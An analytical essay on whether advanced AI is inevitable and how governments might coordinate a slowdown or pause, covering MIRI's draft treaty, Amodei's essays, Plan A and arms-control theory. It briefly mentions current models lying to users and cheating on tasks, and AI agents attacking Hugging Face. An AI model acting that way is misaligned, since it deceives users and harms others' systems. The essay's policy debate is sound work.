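Mechanize's founders rely heavily on simultaneous invention to argue that advanced AI will be built regardless. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases, and Robert Merton later argued that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining.

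If independent inventors keep inventing the same things, the state of knowledge, not the individual, probably determines what gets invented. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenues that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies, even though their civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

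The Aztec comparison is weaker than it looks. The Aztecs built one of the largest cities in the world without iron tools or carts, so societies can evidently develop in quite a different order. The aluminium and telephone cases are solid, but they only show that one inventor's decision makes little difference. If Bell had given up in 1875, Gray would have given the world the telephone. This is good evidence that a single AI company can't stop the technology by closing its laboratory, but not about what happens when all the potential inventors hold back together, since nobody had asked Bell and Gray to do that and neither had a reason to.

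The lists are also biased, because they can only include inventions that somebody made. If people decided against a technology and kept to that decision, it would not appear on the lists.

AI's inventors are also far from independent. Borretti points out that the same researchers move between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that all the companies tend to use the same methods in the same years. They scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, then turned to synthetic data and reasoning models, and then to reinforcement learning. So when two laboratories reach the same result within months, one may well have learned from the other. No company can keep a method to itself for long, but slowing the few companies where the methods originate should slow the others too.

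Historians and sociologists of technology object more generally that a path looks like the only possible one after people have taken it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives a well-known example in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. Missiles became steadily more accurate for decades, and many people regarded this as natural technical progress. MacKenzie found that particular engineers and officers had fought for accuracy against colleagues who thought it unnecessary. Airlines bought related navigation systems but cared more about reliability and cost, and their suppliers largely stopped improving accuracy once it was good enough.

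This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks technology has a direction of its own, but a weaker one to Dafoe, who could answer that the Soviet Union and the United States both ended up with accurate missiles because they were competing. Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the systems themselves. If they are right, better data on what AI can do will not settle these debates.

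### The value of the prize

Advanced AI would be worth an enormous amount of money, and many people think this guarantees that someone will build it. Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner helps a human cleaner, but each room still needs a person in it. If robots can do the whole job, a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to virtually every job, and they expect any nation that abstains from AI to fall far behind the rest.

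They acknowledge that societies have blocked valuable technologies before, and they offer a rule for when restraint works. It works when there are good substitutes, as with nuclear power, or when the benefits would take decades to arrive, as with human cloning, but fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". The rule is sensible. They concede that even in that last case it may be possible to delay the technology or regulate its use, and deny only that humanity can forgo it entirely.

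Borretti gives two answers to the argument from economic value. The first is that a superintelligent economy might grow explosively, but humans would have lost control of it and would probably not benefit. This is a good reason for a well-informed government to abstain, but it won't deter an executive who thinks the danger is small or who expects to become rich before it arrives. The second is that wealthy democracies turn down economic benefits all the time. They have made it extremely hard to build nuclear power stations, or even houses, so they should be able to regulate something that might kill everyone. But a country that builds too few houses doesn't give its rivals a military advantage, so the comparison answers the argument from economic value only when competition is left out.

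How much developers can gain from advanced AI also depends partly on the law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that emerging technologies develop where there is money to be made, but denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses and punishes others. For instance, if developers had to pay for all the damage their systems caused, some projects would stop being profitable. Lovely likewise argues that technology results from choices people make under powerful pressures, and that people can change those pressures.

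The money involved may make such laws hard to pass. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and light regulation, and he blames the "trillions of dollars per year" at stake. Borretti thinks the AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, but Amodei's account carries more weight because he had campaigned for these measures himself.

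### Falling costs and the few companies at the frontier

Borretti's best argument against inevitability is that so few organisations can do this work. By Borretti's count there are in effect two frontier AI companies, both in the same city, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly forward. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" Borretti asks. The spread of nuclear weapons would once have looked much more certain, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them and even North Korea eventually built one, whereas only the United States and China are in the AI race.

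Counting only two companies leaves out Google, which also trains frontier models, but the point holds whether there are three or six. Unlike Bell's telephone, a frontier model can't be built in a workshop, and a handful of governments have authority over all the companies that can train one. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, goes further and claims that only one country can produce a frontier model, which raises the question of whether the United States could slow down unilaterally.

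The usual reply is that the concentration is temporary. Staying at the frontier has become more expensive, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly as researchers find more efficient methods and chips improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. (Besiroglu and Erdil, who both worked on the estimate, later founded Mechanize with Barnett.) At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $5.5 million in five years (7.5 halvings) and about $30,000 in ten, even if chips got no cheaper.

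If some level of AI ability is dangerous, a few companies will be able to reach it first, then thousands of organisations, and perhaps eventually individuals. The ten-year figure is doubtful, because few trends of this kind last that long. The trend also came from researchers who were free to experiment, so an agreement that limited their experiments would slow it, but probably not stop it. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller projects each year.

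If one of the leading American AI companies stopped development, the others would soon pass it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that these companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

Chinese developers are behind American ones, and catching up is easier than leading. If all the American companies stopped tomorrow, Chinese developers might catch up, but to go further they would have to make the expensive discoveries themselves, without stronger American models to learn from. They would also have fewer chips. Anthropic says democracies hold a "substantial lead in compute", though it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for the export controls that would preserve this lead.

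The concentration Borretti describes is therefore real, but it won't last. An agreement between two governments could cover nearly all frontier work today, but the same coverage might require dozens of signatories in ten years. The American lead doesn't remove the need for China's cooperation either. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead.

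### What Amodei changed his mind about

Amodei runs one of the few companies that an agreement would have to cover, and in 2026 he moved away from part of the inevitability view. In his January essay he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe was so simple that powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or even since humans learned to control fire. He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so "nearly as fast", and that if all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and there is no meaningful way to enforce a deal.

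The remark about the transistor is a claim that AI will arrive some day, and the remark about other companies is about one developer acting alone. Only the point about authoritarian countries counts against coordinated restraint, and it is a prediction about what a few governments would do. Amodei also believed that decisions make a difference. In the next paragraph he proposed a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment to slow them down by a few years, and "spend" the extra lead on building AI more carefully.

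By June his company wanted more than that. Quartz (2026) reports that it called for a pause mechanism involving governments as well as developers. In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, calls this a reversal, and describes his January view as being that it was fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI. "Untenable" is slightly weaker than "impossible", but Amodei did change his position on slowing down, though not on stopping. In November he still called a stop or a pause infeasible, which is in tension with his company's request in June for the option of a temporary pause.

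Amodei says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. These developments make a slowdown more necessary but not much easier to agree on. The evaluators he wants to place inside companies would provide some of the enforcement he found missing in January, at least where companies let them in. He proposes coordinating with authoritarian states only "to the extent this is possible", though Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), reprinting a New York Times report, adds that he thinks a proper slowdown would probably need to include them. So he has not really answered his January argument that these states would keep going.

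Amodei still wants to deny China chips. In January he wanted this instead of an agreement, but by September he was asking for both. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

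Lifland would rather test the prediction about China than assume it. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

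## The case that restraint can be agreed

If American negotiators tested China's willingness to slow down, as Lifland proposes, they would need an agreement to offer. Researchers have drafted several, and they disagree mainly about when to stop. Some want governments to halt frontier development early, before anyone knows at what point it becomes dangerous. Others want governments and companies to start building the means to slow development, and to use them if the evidence shows that a slowdown is needed.

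### A draft treaty for a halt

The most detailed plan for an early halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its governance team published a complete draft treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team argues that developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it. Developers still can't stop today's models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, which ought to be far easier. Regulators don't know how to make superintelligence safe either, so the team sees little point in licensing its development.

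The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. The council would start small so that it could change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually, because a partial halt wouldn't last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while reluctant ones might face sanctions.

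The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing AI. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Running at half their peak speed, at the numerical precision developers commonly use for training, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore do little that the treaty forbids.

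A limit on training operations weakens as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 achieves about as much as one of 3 × 10²⁴ did when MIRI published the draft. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the draft's most intrusive part and probably the hardest to enforce, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a data centre. Inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers.

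The coalition would use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against countries that refused to comply, then sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort it would disrupt their projects, which could presumably mean cyberattacks or force. That threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would be extremely dangerous. The main reason for either of those two to stay in the agreement would be that if it resumed development, the other would too.

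The halt would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. The Executive Council governs the agreement, so Washington and Beijing would presumably decide when that condition was met. It leaves them a lot of room for judgment, and a government that expected to fall behind once development resumed would have a reason to find the evidence insufficient.

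Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. They say the political will does not yet exist, and they set out stages that lead from present conditions to the full agreement. The stages make the plan more believable as a path, but AI keeps improving while governments work through them. The group thought the full agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. More than a year later, developers have much stronger models, which could help with forbidden research even if nobody trained any more.

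The group also concedes that its agreement would have drawbacks. People would go without some useful AI, inspectors might leak sensitive information, and industry and investors would lose money. The United States would give up its technological lead, which is the objection American politicians are most likely to raise. That loss may be smaller than it sounds, because American companies could presumably keep using the models they had already trained, and Chinese companies could no longer train models to match them. But that would give China a reason to refuse the deal or to demand access to the American models in return.

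### Bans, and how they might end

Other campaigners have proposed bans on superintelligence with less detail about how they would work. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and three co-authors proposed that governments ban superintelligence for 20 years. The plan would also ban some of the steps towards it, such as using AI systems to improve other AI systems. In late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban that would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely.

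Experts have disagreed about the danger of AI for decades, so they might never reach such a consensus, and a pause that depends on it might never end. Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, warned in 2023 that an indefinite pause was a real possibility and would be a bad outcome. To enforce one, governments would have to watch more people every year as AI became cheaper to build. A world authority with the power to do that might never give it up, and some critics consider permanent global tyranny as bad as the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent.

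This objection is strong against a decades-long halt but weaker against a short pause, because inspectors could limit themselves to the few large projects near the frontier. A treaty could also expire unless its members voted to renew it. That would guard against a ban that outlasts its purpose, but it would also let one government end a still-necessary ban by refusing to renew it. MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement opens some routes to authoritarian rule, but argue that the current race opens more. They may be right, but under their draft two governments would largely determine which computer science research is legal worldwide.

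### The argument for building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made the fullest case for the other approach in March 2026. He argues that safety research takes time, because at each stage of AI development people must learn to make the next generation of systems safe before they build it. AI systems can do much of this research faster than humans, but they need time too. If there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, then people who would never slow down are planning "to die" in those scenarios.

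Anyone who grants that such scenarios are realistic will find the argument hard to reject. It supports having the ability to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", but doesn't establish when anyone should use them. Someone who thinks the danger is probably small can still want the brakes, provided they take few resources to build and do no harm in the meantime. This helps explain why the July statement by AI companies' employees, which asked for tools, attracted so many signatures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories don't agree with one another.

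Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulation within a country, at least compared with the alternatives. Governments exist partly to solve problems that private companies won't solve by themselves. He would require an AI company to make a safety case (an evidence-based argument that its system is safe) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The company could go ahead only after a neutral third party had certified the safety case.

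No authority can impose such a rule on the whole world, and Carlsmith isn't sure he would want one to. He looks instead to treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspection bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls. Countries could also build their data centres where rivals could easily attack them, so that each side could respond quickly if the other broke the agreement. He also doubts that one side always gains by racing when the other holds back.

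Carlsmith concedes that restraint has substantial drawbacks. He worries most that an international agreement would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that cautious countries would unwisely cede ground to authoritarian ones. A badly designed slowdown could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Chips and ideas can also accumulate while development is stopped (an "overhang"), so that AI improves in one large jump when development resumes, leaving society little time to adapt. He concludes that these drawbacks could someday outweigh the benefits of every available form of restraint, even if a significant risk of losing control remained.

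He also thinks that shutting down all AI development avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is writing an agreement that allows safety experiments but forbids similar ones that make AI more capable. Restraint is usually meant to give safety researchers more time, and they need capable AI systems to study and to help with the work. A total shutdown is easier to police, but it could waste the extra time by stopping their experiments too.

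### What would have to be true before Anthropic paused

Anthropic's request in June for a pause mechanism put similar reasoning into company policy. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said this would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

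Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that the chips have many other uses, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Past arms-control regimes took decades to build, and it wrote, "We don't have that long." It said that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would do little more than change which company was in front.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested how such a pause might start and end. Evaluators would test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related research and notify the other developers, who would pause theirs too. They would then study the capability, add precautions, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Both the decision to pause and the decision to resume depend on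 good tests. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, whom the Associated Press quoted in September, thinks regulation will have less force until companies develop "scientifically valid" ways of measuring their models.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described Anthropic's June statement as an appeal to the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause. That overstates it, because Anthropic asked only for the option to do so. The commentary's point about timing is stronger. Days before the statement, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. A company about to raise money from investors has a reason to sound responsible and an equally strong reason not to stop, so a promise with demanding conditions would suit it very well.

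The companies could answer this suspicion by taking some steps before every condition is met. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, goes further and asks what makes a joint pause so difficult. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks whether anyone thinks that, if the four talked and decided to pause together, they would fail to get other people's cooperation or work out how to police the pause.

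Her question is a good one for a pause of a few months, which would leave the American companies ahead of China. For a longer pause, the four would need Chinese developers to stop as well. They would also need patient investors and legal permission to agree among themselves.

### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Amodei's September essay describes four levels of agreement that democracies might reach with authoritarian states, ranked by difficulty, according to the Associated Press's summary. The ranking is plausible because each level requires governments to give up more, and the later ones also require them to reveal more.

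Amodei thinks governments could most easily ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons or helping users make them. Almost no government benefits when strangers can build such weapons, and the ban would not limit competition to build better AI. Because it would not limit that competition, it would also do almost nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

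It would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body. Governments would have to share some information about their models, and companies might have to hold back a product that failed. Tests before release also wouldn't cover the months a company can spend using a model internally to build the next one, which is when recursive self-improvement would happen.

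A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because extra missiles beyond a certain number add little to a deterrent, while recursive self-improvement compounds. If two rivals start level and one improves its systems by 5% a month while the other secretly manages 10%, the cheater is about three times as far along after two years. Each side would therefore need to see inside the other's laboratories, which neither of the easier agreements requires.

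A mild speed limit, such as Amodei's compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to improve later ones, might not slow AI very much. Lifland and the AI Futures Project estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They estimate that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would cause delays of two and four weeks respectively, if it stayed in place throughout. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Amodei wants an agency to have the power to lengthen the wait substantially, and most of the benefit would probably depend on that power.

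Amodei considers a "full pacing, or even 'pause'" the hardest to implement. Under it, the participating governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. They would all give up military and economic advantages at once, and a country that secretly kept going would have the most to gain.

Washington and Beijing have not yet reached even the easiest level. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for taking steps during a state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments might move from there to harder agreements as officials get to know one another and learn what the other side will accept. But a ban on biological weapons wouldn't give anyone access to a data centre, so inspectors would learn little from it that would help them verify a speed limit.

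### Rules written by the leading companies

Before any of this, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which may require a waiver from antitrust (competition) law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would then decide how fast the technology advances. The Associated Press quotes him as saying that commercially aligned companies must not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf has a similar worry about Amodei in particular, whose company, Anthropic, he thinks is winning the race. He notes that Anthropic is telling investors it could address a market worth $30 trillion.

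Gomez competes with these companies, but his objection is sound. Companies that meet to agree on safety can also agree on prices, or on requirements that only they can afford. The simplest remedy is for a legislature to set the limits. Companies don't need a waiver to obey a law, and smaller developers and the public can take part in writing it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks a negotiated slowdown is "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggests that governments could act without the companies' agreement by holding them responsible for the risks their products pose, or by restricting data centres' access to electricity and water.

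Rules also differ in whom they favour. A compulsory wait that applies only to frontier models slows the leaders and gives companies like Cohere time to catch up. Detailed safety cases and resident evaluators cost a small company roughly as much as they cost a large one, so they burden the small company more.

A further problem is that the evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and says they are the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Tabassi replies that until companies settle the terms and publish them, such auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but an AI company that invites evaluators in can end the arrangement or decide what they see. Amodei's November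 proposals partly address her objection. They would make evaluators compulsory, require testing by government agencies or bodies they license, and let the government block a dangerous model even if its developer used it only internally. These measures would all require legislation.

### Plan A, year by year

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a story with specific dates about how governments could handle AI well. The group calls it Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. AI keeps improving under joint supervision until 2035, when the two countries pause development. They restart in 2040, and superintelligence arrives that year instead of in 2030, as it would have without the agreement. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is for development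 to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The agreement depends on events before 2029 frightening Washington and Beijing enough to act. According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, AI disrupts labour markets and strengthens cyberattacks until policymakers stop thinking of the race as merely commercial. This assumes that the damage is serious enough to be noticed but mild enough to recover from, and that both governments respond by wanting a deal. The agreement comes only a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, so it would be too late if superintelligence were to arrive more than a year earlier than forecast.

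In the Plan A scenario, governments and auditors track chips and large data centres from 2029 to 2035, while several companies in several countries develop AI slowly. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, calls this joint regulatory regime the "linchpin" of the plan. Having many developers is meant to prevent any one company or country from gaining sole control of superintelligence. But more developers near the frontier means more places where somebody could cheat. Inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, whereas under MIRI's draft any large training run is a breach.

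Plan A would sacrifice much less economic growth than a halt would. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about it, write that economic growth would still roughly double every year. This should make the agreement easier to accept in 2029. It could make the pause in 2035 harder, since the parties would have to forgo further progress when AI was making them richer than ever. They would also have to recognise when AI had reached the right level of ability to stop. By then, AI would be much closer to superintelligence than it is today, so a country that broke the agreement could get there sooner.

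The restart in 2040 assumes that five years are enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and that both governments will accept the same evidence of success. Lifland writes that the overall goal is to prevent dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. That condition might not be met by 2040. The governments would then have to extend the pause, with all the difficulties of an indefinite halt, or restart before they were ready.

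The agreement also has to survive for eleven years. If its chance of collapse were 5% each year, it would have a 57% chance of lasting that long. If there is no deal, the fallback is Plan B, in which the United States develops AI slowly and tries to slow China down too.

### What delay would cost

Some objections would apply even to an agreement that worked perfectly. Advanced AI might cure diseases, and people would die waiting for it. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes in the September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

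A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths. A one-year delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million. If the risk is 10% and waiting would remove all of it, a delay of up to about 13 years is worthwhile on this basis. If superintelligence would prevent only a quarter of deaths, the limit is more than 50 years.

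Plan A's ten-year delay passes this test. MIRI's halt might last decades, and it fails if superintelligence would prevent all deaths and the risk is only 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues use to persuade readers less alarmed than they are. The halt passes easily if the risk is as high as MIRI believes. It also passes if the lives of future generations count, since extinction would prevent all of them. No delay passes if waiting doesn't make AI any safer.

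### Where the two camps part

Both camps want the United States and China at the centre of an agreement, and both would verify it partly by monitoring chips. They disagree partly about what kind of problem safety is. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small "with the right choices", such as careful training and strong safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. MIRI's researchers think that nobody yet has the basic knowledge this requires, so careful work with present methods would still end in disaster. If they are right, a slower pace helps only when it lasts until somebody makes the missing discoveries.

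The camps also disagree about whether safety researchers need stronger models. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying for this purpose, but he calls current ones a "gold mine" of insight. He may be right about both. But future models will presumably teach researchers even more, so the same reasoning could always justify building one more generation. MIRI answers that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Lifland's preferred first step, a pause in AI research and development now, would let researchers keep studying the models they already have.

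The most important disagreement is whether anyone will recognise the moment to stop. Supporters of building the brakes expect tests, accidents or evaluators inside companies to provide evidence in time. MIRI set its limit low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces something dangerous. Häggström draws the same conclusion from his image of driving through fog near a cliff, writing that a driver who can't see the edge needs to stop the car.

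The plans are more alike in practice than the arguments behind them. MIRI wants measures ready for when governments have the will to use them, which is also the purpose of building the brakes. Lifland would accept either MIRI's treaty or Plan A. Negotiators could start work on chip tracking and inspections before choosing between the two. They would have to choose before writing limits into a treaty, because MIRI's limits would forbid training new frontier models from the start, while Plan A's would allow it for years.

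## The standards arms-control scholars apply

Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty would both have the United States and China limit a technology that each wants for itself. Scholars of arms control have studied bargains like this for more than sixty years. They disagree about how often such bargains are worth having, but have learned a lot about which ones rivals can reach and keep.

### Cooperation between potential enemies

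The usual definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. It covers all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that is meant to make war less likely, limit its violence if it comes, or reduce the costs of preparing for it. Under this definition, an agreement need not abolish any weapons, and the parties need not trust each other.

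Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as part of sensible military policy between countries that stayed hostile. For example, if two nuclear powers both make their missiles hard to destroy in a surprise attack, neither has to fire first in a crisis, and both are safer. Writing thirty years later in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis recalls how unusual this view was. Most supporters of disarmament had thought that it would either follow from better relations or produce them. The fundamental postulate of arms control, according to Jervis, is that hostile states almost always share some military interests.

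He also explains that it stops being useful when a government believes only superior strength will deter its enemy. Then only one of the two can be secure, and any limit that preserves a balance looks dangerous. A government that thinks this way about AI will refuse every agreement under which it might lose the lead.

### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who influenced American defence policy from the 1970s, thought arms control was misconceived. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that countries hostile enough to need limits on each other's weapons are too hostile to agree on any that matter, while friendly countries could agree but don't need to. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, quotes his conclusion that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Gray reasoned that weapons result from political quarrels, so negotiating over weapons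 doesn't address the cause, and that governments reduce their forces anyway once a quarrel ends.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the paradox to the present. The United States wants to preserve the existing international order, which it calls stability, but Russia and China want to change it, so the three have no common goal to write into a treaty. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that Washington keeps to the letter and even the "spirit" of agreements, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. Payne, who wrote the foreword to her study, thinks American officials are slow to call out violations because they want to protect the negotiating process. The same institute, which Payne co-founded, published all three works, so they are restatements of one school's view more than independent findings.

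Dodge and Trachtenberg both cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the superpowers restricted missile defences. American officials expected that Soviet leaders would then see less need for offensive missiles, but the Soviet arsenal grew enormously. Much of this growth was legal, because the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but allowed both sides to put several warheads on each missile, which both did. So the episode is evidence of a badly chosen limit as well as of Soviet ambition. The United States has abandoned agreements too. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, observes that Russia has tended to cheat on them and the United States to withdraw, as it did from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and later from the nuclear deal with Iran, when the other side was complying.

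Perkovich answers the paradox by arguing that restraint and good relations reinforce each other, so an agreement can help create the conditions it needs. History supports this only modestly. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, thought politics had driven arms control much more than the reverse. Jervis, who is far more sympathetic to arms control than Gray was, concedes that its successes in the late 1980s came less from clever proposals than from changes inside the Soviet Union.

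But "impossible" is too strong. Washington and Moscow signed the 1972 agreements while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Gray could reply that those agreements were unimportant, but if he dismisses every agreement between enemies because enemies signed it, no evidence could count against him. The paradox also treats hostility as all or nothing. Suppose instead that hostility, h, runs from 0 to 1, that the need for an agreement equals h, and that the chance of reaching one equals 1 − h. Need multiplied by chance is then zero at both extremes, as Gray says, but highest at h = ½. The true curves are unknown, but agreements between moderately hostile states could be both possible and useful.

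The paradox is also weaker for AI than for missiles because part of the need for agreement has nothing to do with hostility. The United States needs no treaty limiting British missiles, because it doesn't expect Britain to fire them. But if a developer might lose control of a powerful AI system, its own government and its country's allies all have reason to worry. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries should set aside their disagreements about surveillance, censorship and military uses and agree in advance on which warning signs would require developers to slow down, because neither government benefits from losing control. Hostility still matters, since each country may fear the other's lead more than it fears an accident.

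### How rare agreements are

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. They are only somewhat more common than wars between states. The count is generous because it includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

These figures show that a forecaster who knows only that two states are rivals should expect no agreement between them in a given year. They don't show how often attempts succeed, because nobody has counted how often governments seriously tried and failed. Governments signed most of the agreements after 1950, so the rate in earlier centuries may be a poor guide to today's.

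In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't agree to limit arms more often, given the money they would save. Military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016, and two countries that would otherwise match each other's weapons could keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to build fewer. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it is complying can let inspectors in, so there must also be a reason governments are unwilling to do that.

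### Seeing enough without showing too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its fuel is and how well it is guarded. They therefore conclude that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement).

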